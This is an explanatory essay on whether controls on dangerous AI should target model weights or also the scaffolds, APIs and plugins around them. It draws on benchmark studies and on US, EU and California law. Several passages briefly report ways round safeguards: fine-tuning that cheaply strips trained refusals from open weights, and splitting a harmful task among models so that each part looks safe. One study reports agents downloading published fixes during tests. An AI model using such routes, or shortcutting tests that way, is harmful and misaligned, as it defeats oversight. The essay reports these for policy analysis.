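# Whether controls on dangerous AI should apply to the model or also to the agents, plugins and APIs that deliver its outputs

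## The parts of an AI product and the places a rule can apply

Controls on dangerous AI are the laws, licences and technical safeguards that governments and companies use to keep AI systems from helping people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. The most capable of these systems are built on a foundation model, which a company trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. On its own, a foundation model only turns text, images or sound into more text, images or sound, and somebody has to build software around it before it can edit a file or book a flight. People who agree that a capability is dangerous can therefore disagree about where to stop it, whether at the model, the software around it, the service that sells access, or the person using them. The object, activity or company that a rule covers is its point of control.

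So far the model has received most of the attention. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic calls that understandable, since core capabilities come from the model, but adds that an agent's behaviour also depends on the instructions and guardrails around the model, the tools it can use and the environment it runs in. Anthropic trains the Claude models and sells much of the software around them, so it has a stake in how widely lawmakers spread responsibility. Even so, following a single request through a product supports the observation.

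### One request, followed to its effect

Suppose a company sells invoicing software, and one of its engineers suspects that customers can read each other's invoices by editing a web address. She asks a coding agent to find and fix the flaw. The job is harmless because the code belongs to her company. It is also routine now. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, for example, scans a company's code, tests each suspected flaw and drafts a patch for the company's staff to approve.

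*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the traffic behind a similar tool, Codex, from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A program on the engineer's laptop bundles her request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the folder she is working in, and sends the bundle to a server that runs the model. The server returns either a final message for her or a request to run a tool, such as a command that prints a file's contents. If it returns a tool request, the laptop program runs the command, adds the result to the bundle and sends everything back. This can repeat hundreds of times before a final message appears. The model produces text that requests an action and other software carries it out, so the model never opens or changes a file itself.

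For legal purposes, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) puts less weight on what a part is called than on whether it has a distinct actor and a distinct point of control. So the questions to ask about each part are who runs it, who can change it, and who can switch it off.

The model weights, the numbers learned in training, are at the centre of the product. Sun and colleagues count the weights and the architecture (the specification for computing with them) as the model, and nearly everything else as the wider system. The company that trained the model, the upstream developer, keeps the weights on its own or rented servers and can retrain or withdraw the model. The invoicing company can do neither. At most it can pay for fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples. The upstream developer keeps the fine-tuned weights too, which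 matters because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without its developer.

Some of the provider's safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests, and others are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. The provider runs both kinds and can alter or disable them. If a filter mistakes the engineer's question about leaking invoices for an attack, she cannot overrule it. Companies tend to release the whole bundle as a "model", which blurs the boundary between the model and the software around it, though Sun and colleagues point out that the labels have begun to shift. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic later made the same change.

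The next part is the API, the interface through which the laptop program sends requests to a model that stays on its provider's servers. The provider decides who gets an account and which models the account can reach. The provider and the customer's program each control part of a request's content. In Codex, as Bolin explains, OpenAI's server writes the system message, the text with the highest priority, while the customer's program supplies the tool list and the instructions. A provider can also control a model through its products, offering it in one and withholding it from another. Anthropic runs security scans with Claude Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, only inside its own hosted app; the version of Claude Security that runs in the customer's coding tool uses whatever models the customer's account already includes. Many customers buy access through a cloud company such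 as Amazon or Microsoft, which can also cut them off.

The program on the laptop is the scaffold, the software that prompts the model, gives it tools and memory, and runs it in a loop. A model plus a scaffold that takes actions over many steps is an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "scaffolding", while engineers increasingly say "harness". Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) places in this layer the conditions that determine whether an action the model proposes is carried out, such as permissions, approval gates and limits on how long the loop may run. In the example, the invoicing company controls all of these. OpenAI wrote the scaffold but has published the source code, so the company can rewrite it. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the program works with any model behind a compatible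 interface. If OpenAI closed the company's account, the engineer could use the same scaffold with another developer's model.

She might instead have bought the agent from a smaller firm that built it on another company's model. That firm would be a downstream developer, meaning a company or person who modifies someone else's model or builds a product on it. There are many of them. One service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models had over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 and over 18,000 by the end of that year, according to Microsoft figures cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025).

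The agent files a ticket in the company's issue tracker and sends the patch to its code-hosting service through plugins, which are connectors that let a model or agent use an outside tool, database or service. Many follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created and then gave to the Linux Foundation. The outside service, or whoever wrote the connector, usually runs the plugin and can change it even during a task, since the protocol lets a plugin alter its list of tools while the agent is working. Either the service or the user can cut the connection. The scaffold's own protections may not cover plugins. Codex confines its built-in commands to a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the machine, but Bolin makes clear that plugins have to enforce their own limits.

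Then the patch has to take effect. In Anthropic's *Claude Security*, it stays on a separate branch of the code until a person approves it. That approval is probably the most useful point in the chain to stop a change, because a change can't always be undone later. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to its coding agent, explains that the program takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so the user can restore it, but cannot undo a change to a remote database or a live deployment. Up to this point, little in the chain has depended on whose code it was. A request to find the same flaw in a rival's software would have passed through the same weights, API and scaffold, and could have been stopped only where a safeguard could tell the two cases apart.

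### When the user runs every part

In a variation on this example, the upstream developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model, and the invoicing company runs a copy on its own machines. The table shows who can then switch off each part.

| Part | Model on the provider's servers | Published weights on the user's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Upstream developer | User |
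| Provider's safeguards | Upstream developer | User, who can also leave them out |
| API | Provider, or the cloud company that resells access | User, if there is one at all |
| Scaffold | User, or the provider if the provider hosts it | User |
| Plugin | Outside service or user | Outside service or user |
| Effect | Whoever runs the affected system | Whoever runs the affected system |

The upstream developer no longer controls the copies, because it can stop offering the download but cannot recall what people already have. Refusals trained into the model remain in the copies, though Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning removed them at fairly low cost and left the model's abilities largely intact. Separate filters are absent unless the user installs them. Only the last two rows of the table are unchanged, so an outsider who wants to stop a self-run agent has to act at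 the service it connects to or the system it targets.

This often attracts honest users. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, argues that a security team responding to a break-in is better off with a model it has already vetted and can freeze at one version than with a hosted model that may refuse legitimate forensic work when the team most needs it. Williams and colleagues add that developers who have the weights may be better able to find and fix the risks of their own modifications than developers with only API access. Both points are fair, but they assume the user wants the safeguards to work.

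### Kinds of control

A licence or ban determines whether an activity may go ahead, with a licence requiring permission in advance. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in the country because of how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the ban applied to the service, but the disputed data may already have been embedded in the model, which the remedy did not affect.

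A duty on a company leaves the activity legal but requires the company to address its risks. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models and protect them with adequate cybersecurity.

Some controls do not require a law. Technical safeguards, for example, are features of the product itself, such as a setting that makes a coding agent ask the user before it runs a command.

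An end-use rule applies based on who will use an item and for what, even if the item is on no control list. The EU AI Act's "high-risk" category is similar. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the category depends largely on intended use in areas such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that repairs invoicing software would probably fall outside it, but much the same agent could fall inside if its maker sold it to courts for help with judgments. The obligations for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

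In practice these kinds of rule overlap, and a company can meet a duty on one part of a product by controlling another. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models accepts input and output filters and staged API access as ways to reduce a model's risks, so a duty on the model can lead to controls on access to it.

### Three answers

In *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, Sabbah and Uziel (2026) sort existing laws by the layer they regulate. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies mainly to developers of the most advanced models, while the EU's high-risk rules apply mostly to applications. They note that agents span the layers.

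Supporters of model-level controls would regulate the foundation model and the company that trains it. They would require testing before release, security for the weights and perhaps conditions on publishing them. They argue that the dangerous ability comes from the model, and that the companies training such models are few and have the money to address it.

Others would regulate how people use a model, and the agents, plugins and services they use it through, but not the model itself. They argue that the same model can repair one company's code and break into another's, so the harm comes from how it is used, and the people closest to the use are the ones who can see it.

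The remaining position is to control both the model and the products that deliver its outputs, with separate obligations for the parties responsible for each. Its supporters point out that downstream developers can undo a model's safeguards, and that the original developer cannot foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues favour a cautious version, in which duties start with upstream developers and lawmakers add targeted duties for downstream developers where their modifications can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

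### The comparison with weapons

It is easy to describe AI products in terms of delivery, though Liu argues that a scaffold is more than a "delivery mechanism for the model". Arms-control negotiators have long distinguished a weapon's payload, such as a warhead, from the missile, aircraft or sprayer that carries it to a target, and they have had to decide whether to restrict the payload, the carrier or both. In this comparison, the model and the dangerous ability in its weights are the payload, and the scaffold, plugins and API are the carrier. A government that licensed models and ignored agents would then resemble one that counted warheads and ignored missiles. The comparison is inexact. A missile extends a warhead's reach without making the explosion bigger, whereas Liu cites tests in which changing the scaffold changed how well an agent did the same task. And when a company sells access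 through an API, the model stays on the company's servers and only its output reaches the user.

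## Whether dangerous capability lies in the model or in what is built around it

The comparison with weapons treats the model as the dangerous part. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed that assumption in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. They wrote mainly about misuse, from terrorism to cheating on homework.

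### The argument from context

Their first example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful file or web page. An honest colleague could also send an email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A developer could reliably keep its model from writing phishing emails only by keeping it from writing any emails, which would also affect marketing and many other uses.

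Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons. They wrote that information on making pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard steps are practical ones, such as obtaining materials and growing cells without infecting oneself. Most questions that arise are ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse bioengineering altogether. A model that refused to write falsehoods would not end disinformation either. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false content did. A propagandist could have a model summarise real news accurately, then add the misleading context by hand.

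They conclude from this that defences against misuse belong mainly at the places where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses work against phishing whoever wrote the email, and screening of DNA orders follows the same principle. They would still require every host, of open or closed models, to monitor for misuse and report it, because someone reviewing an account's history may see hundreds of queries, whereas the model processes one at a time. They also admit that moving the defences outward burdens everyone else. For example, people can no longer treat a realistic video as evidence that something happened.

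In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng distinguished a technology from its applications to argue against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that could have made developers of large models liable for certain severe harms. An electric motor, Ng wrote, is a technology, while a blender, a dialysis machine and a guided bomb are applications of it. If a law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. The law might prevent some bombs, but it would also prevent blenders and dialysis machines. Inspectors also cannot tell from the motor whether a blender is safe. Ng would therefore regulate applications and ban some outright. In an essay for TIME, he added that a pencil manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will write illegal speech with its pencils. Ng runs an AI investment fund, so he has an interest in light rules for developers,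 but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Safety engineers' experience with real motors partly supports him. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a car-industry standard that lets engineers assess a component apart from any particular vehicle. One of them advised on an electric-vehicle motor that a carmaker could fit at each wheel or only at the rear, and considering every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. Safety engineers also look for common causes, which are single faults that make many systems fail together, and McDermid and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to act autonomously could be a common cause of many different harms. A motor is a poor guide to that risk because it contributes only motion to a guided bomb, whereas a model might supply much of the expertise an attacker lacks.

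### The reply

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model, and sometimes at the system or the setting in which people use it. He thinks working out which takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already made some exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they want models to refuse to produce it. They originally also listed sexual images of people who had not consented, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. They added that many developers refuse to generate any nudes, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff. The correction suggests that asking how much honest users lose when a model refuses a whole category is a better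 test than asking whether safety is "a model property". Honest users lose little if an image generator won't draw nudes but a great deal if a chatbot won't write emails. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument best explains phishing and disinformation, while O'Keefe's position fits dangers in a narrow category that few honest users need.

Biology is somewhere in between. Refusing all biology questions would do a lot of harm, but refusing a small set of specialised ones might not, provided that specialists have another way to get answers. Wybitul (2025) proposes a model with a separate virology component. When a question activates that component, the system checks whether the user has clearance for virology, and stops the answer if not. This control depends on both the model, which detects the topic, and the account, which supplies the missing context. *Position: Capability Control Should be a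 Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) goes further and recommends combining limits on the training data, changes to the weights and guardrails on the deployed system, since each can fail in different ways.

Two claims in the 2024 argument look weaker now. The first is that models add little to what is already on the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested advanced models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found rapid improvement in every domain tested, with models quickly overtaking expert baselines. The second is that the model lacks context. An agent that builds the web page, writes the email and sends it has all the context. However, an attacker can still withhold the rest of the plan, or divide a harmful task among several models so that each handles a part that looks safe.

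Both essays are about where a defence can tell good uses from bad ones. A model could be a poor place to do that and still supply most of the capability, and researchers can measure how much it supplies.

### Counting improvements made after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a model gains from what people add after its main training, including tools, better prompts and scaffolds. Each addition had raised scores on different benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), so it was hard to compare a gain in mathematics with one in reading. Davidson and colleagues converted all the gains into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a model trained with compute C and then improved, they estimated the compute C′ that a model without the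 improvement would need to reach the same score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a later addition has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some benchmark. The model now performs on that benchmark like one trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If teaching it to use the addition took 1% as much compute as the original training, total training compute rises only to 3.03 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure Narayanan and Kapoor saw policymakers converging on, would cover the model trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations but not the improved one, although both score the same.

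Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. One was Toolformer, a fairly small model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. But it showed no significant improvement at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

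LATS is a scaffold in which the model tries several courses of action, checks the results and continues with the most promising. GPT-3.5 in this scaffold outperformed GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming benchmark, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took 10 times the training compute. LATS needed no extra training, but it used about 80 times as much compute for each problem. Part of the compute had therefore moved from training the model to running it, where a threshold on training compute doesn't count it.

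Davidson and colleagues' estimates are rough. They ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. When they repeated their estimate for step-by-step reasoning prompts on more recent models, they found smaller gains. A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a model five times better trained in general, because extra training tends to help with many tasks, whereas a calculator helps with sums. The ratio also has no meaning where the bare model cannot do the task at all, as in their example of an agent that ran chemistry experiments through a laboratory robot.

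### The same model in different scaffolds

More recent studies keep the model and the tasks the same and change only the software around the model, and some find very large gaps in scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 position paper, cites figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold for software engineering, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues describe the general-purpose scaffold as requiring the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search. Much of the gap may come from this awkward fit. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports smaller differences on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-repair tasks. Changing the scaffold there moved the score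 by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison with preregistered hypotheses. It covered five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The three scaffolds were a simple loop, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and one that wrote a plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, compared with 6 points for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the difference.

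Chance accounts for some of these gaps too, because an agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed only once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software repairs, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Over 445 easier tasks and four models, Claude Code, Anthropic's full product, differed by an average of 0.2 points from mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. Differences were larger for some pairings of model and scaffold. The third scaffold, OpenCode, trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another.

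In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 184 software issues when its results from five scaffolds were combined, but only 147 in the best single scaffold. The paper treats the other 37 as issues that a better scaffold could solve. Some of them probably are, but Liu and Han found that the tasks a scaffold alone solved changed from one run to the next, so some of the 37 were likely solved only because the model had five attempts. This should not reassure defenders much, since an attacker can usually make several attempts too.

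METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, asked whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. It measures a model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 had about the same time horizon in Claude Code as in a very simple loop. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of repeated resamplings of the results, while GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) barely changed the result. METR's tasks run without human input, whereas people usually check on Claude Code and Codex as they work, so the products may perform better in ordinary use than in these tests.

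*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, offers a hypothesis that would reconcile these results. Below some minimum, with no loop or tools, an agent cannot work at all. The first few additions, such as a command line and a way to edit files, raise success quickly, and further work on the scaffold mostly improves safety and convenience. Under this hypothesis, the large gaps come from scaffolds that are poorly connected or badly suited to the task, and the small ones from comparisons between products that are all good enough. Liu and Han cite a result that fits this well, in which a single scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

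Scaffolds can also change what a task costs, though how much depends on the model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. Gundlach and colleagues found that a specialised scaffold sometimes matched the general-purpose one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. In their study, scaffolds also explained more of the variation in scores at a given price than models did, although this result depends heavily on using that one general-purpose scaffold as the baseline. Lower prices matter for misuse because more people can then afford to keep trying.

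### Different models in the same scaffold

Changing the model usually has a larger effect than changing one competent scaffold for another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that SWE-agent with added tools scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4. Another scaffold rose from 52.8% to 76.8% as newer Claude models replaced older ones. The survey also cites another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five scaffolds using the same model and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Most of these results came from single runs.

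*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested twelve models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The models' average scores across scaffolds ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, while the scaffolds' average scores across models ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, the top-scoring scaffold, though it led the second by only a hundredth of a point. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, also graded 90 of the 100 tasks, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking of the models.

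Some models' scores varied much more between scaffolds than the averages suggest. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in Pi, a minimal scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full ranged from 56.0% to 38.1%. Each figure covers 900 attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The three best models differed from one another by only 1.1 points on average, so for someone choosing among them the scaffold mattered more than the model. But some of the difference between scaffolds comes from missing references, which have little to do with ability and would not matter to someone with a harmful purpose. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, yet 331 failed solely because the agent did not name its sources. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw.

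The result also depends on which models are compared. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds. The 2.7% measures how much the tested models differ from one another, not how much a model contributes to the work. If all three had been equally good, the figure would have been zero, even though the agent could not have worked without a model.

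A scaffold can also make up for much of the difference between a large and a small model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a basic command-line scaffold and in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models.

| Model | Basic scaffold | Codex | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
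| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The smallest model was 13.1 points behind the largest in the basic scaffold but 2.6 points behind in Codex. A rule that covered only the largest model would have left nearly the same ability on this benchmark available through the smallest model in Codex.

### Whether better models need less help

The table suggests that strong models gain less from a good scaffold, and some other results agree. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, adding a scaffold roughly doubled the success of the weaker models on the easiest tasks. The survey reports that GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%, a narrower range even though it covers two models. Part of the reason may be that a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks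 has less room to improve.

The results differ on harder tasks. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but found that at the harder level the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured one. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covered ten models and seven scaffolds, the result depended on the scoring rule. When only full marks counted, a model's average score had almost no correlation with how much it varied across scaffolds (+0.16). With a lower pass mark, stronger models varied much less (−0.73). In ShellBench, run in November 2026, the best models still moved by 5 to 12 points from one scaffold to another. The need for a basic scaffold therefore seems to shrink on tasks that models have nearly mastered, but the evidence does not show that scaffolds stop mattering at the limit of what models can do.

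Of these tests, the closest to a dangerous use involves cyber tasks. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allow. With the larger budgets, they succeeded more often and solved some tasks for the first time. Whoever runs the scaffold decides how long an agent may continue, so the same weights can be much more capable for someone willing to pay for more tokens. Better models are the ones that benefit from this extra spending.

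What an agent can do also depends on what it can access, whatever scaffold it uses. Liu and Han discarded their early runs, in which the agents had web access, because the agent had downloaded the published repair in 71% of trials with the DeepSeek and Qwen models. With web access, the test no longer measured whether the same models and scaffolds could repair code.

According to the measurements, most differences in ability come from the model, provided that the scaffold is competent. That favours some control at the model, because competent scaffolds are easy to replace. The single-tool mini-SWE-agent, for example, came very close to a full commercial product. Strong models are much harder to replace, though a good scaffold can bring a smaller model surprisingly close to them. The scaffold, tools and budget determine how much of the model's ability a particular user gets and what it costs.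 *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce scientific results, found that the effects of model and scaffold cannot be fully separated, because scaffolds limit the routes to a solution and models determine how well an agent uses them.

A developer who tests a model in a weak scaffold may therefore declare it safe too soon. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after the organization improved its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures would start below the capability level considered hazardous. The size of the buffer is hard to choose, since METR's comparison would justify a small one and Starace's a much larger one.

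## Rules that apply to the model and its weights

Because strong models are harder to replace than the scaffolds around them, a government worried about dangerous abilities has good reason to begin with the companies that train the models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined "frontier AI" as foundation models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by letting a non-expert make a chemical weapon. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such rules would cover.

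### Why start with the model

Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous models are harder to control after release. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training and go unnoticed. Once many people use a model, its developer can't reliably stop all of them from misusing it, and if the model spreads beyond the developer's control, users can get around the safeguards completely. They therefore wanted duties to begin before release. A developer would test for dangerous abilities, let outside experts check the results, and decide from them whether and how to release the model.

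There are also practical arguments for regulating the model itself. The few companies that train advanced models are easy to identify, because training takes a large cluster of specialised chips. A fix to the model reaches every product that uses it, so a regulator can deal with one developer instead of thousands of its customers. After a mistake, a company can patch the software built around a model or close a service, but it cannot recall published weights.

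Some later proposals keep this starting point but change what triggers the duties. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should regulate companies, identified by a measure such as research spending, instead of each model that meets a technical test. Rules about individual models can miss company failings such as poor security and careless internal use of unreleased models. The laws of 2025 combine the two approaches to different degrees.

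### The US export control on weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports, issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but one new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered model weights. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide to the rule by the law firm Gibson Dunn, BIS considered weights especially easy to smuggle because anyone with a copy can send it anywhere in the world instantly.

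Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* sets out the tests for whether a model fell under the entry. An exporter first added up the operations used to train the model, including any later fine-tuning. The entry did not apply if the total was below 10<sup>26</sup>. BIS believed that no existing model had reached that figure but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

The entry exempted any model above the threshold whose weights were already published. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model, because BIS had no reason to control a model when anyone could download a stronger one. Each larger open release would therefore raise the effective threshold for closed models.

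The last exemption was for closed models built on published ones. A company could train published weights further and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. For example, if the published model had taken 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the company added 10<sup>25</sup>, the new model was exempt even though the total, 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>, was over the threshold. The exemption would not have applied if the company had done all of that training privately. For a published model of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the 10% limit was higher, so the company could add about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

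Weights that passed none of these tests needed a licence for every destination in the world. BIS would normally approve exports to a group of 18 allied countries and refuse the rest, with an exception for allied companies that stored the weights abroad in secure facilities. The rule also covered weights trained in other countries if the developer had used chips subject to US export controls. Gibson Dunn called the scope of that provision "breathtaking" and doubted that foreign developers would learn of it or submit to it.

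The control therefore applied only to the weights. Mondaq notes that the entry did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or the code around it. A scaffold or plugin added later would not have counted, since it involves no training operations. A vendor who shipped a scaffold together with covered weights would have needed a licence for the weights. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in an archive of AI laws, includes the conditions for approved data centres. These did not prohibit API access to models, but they limited how fast data could leave any interface to the weights, so that nobody could extract the model bit by bit.

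In May 2025, days before the compliance date, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The rule legally remained in force. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, explained that the announcement only began the process of repeal. BIS completed the repeal on 19 November 2026 with a new rule that mainly restricts chips in data centres serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule removed entry 4E091, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that it also removed the provision on foreign-trained weights. The United States no longer lists model weights as a controlled export. BIS never enforced the entry, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

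### The EU's tier for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act separates models from systems. A general-purpose model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The systemic-risk tier applies to the model, and the tier's duties fall on the provider, the company that places the model on the EU market.

A model belongs in the tier if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add to the tier a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria in the Act's annex that include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to.

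Providers in the tier must test their models, including by attacking them, and reduce any risks they find that could affect the EU as a whole. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the equipment it runs on. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission the power to fine providers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Publishing a model's weights does not remove it from the tier, and open-source providers are excused from some of the Act's paperwork only if their models carry no systemic risk.

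The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Providers that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. The chapter on safety and security requires signatories to test the model with scaffolding and tools like those it will have in expected use, and to put at least as much effort into drawing out its abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build around the model and the computing power available when it runs. Access to additional tools is one of the changes that can require a signatory to update its report on the model.

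This fits agents much better than a count of operations does, but it has limits. A start-up that wraps the model in a new scaffold takes on no duties under this tier unless it retrains the model so heavily that it becomes a provider itself. The original provider has to account for the start-up's agent only if it could have foreseen that agent or later learns of it. Much also depends on what "realistic" means. Because Starace and METR disagreed about how much scaffolds matter, two careful providers could test the same model and reach different conclusions about its risk.

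### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and other material changes. Most of its duties depend on the size of the company. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

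Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The statute defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law does not require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

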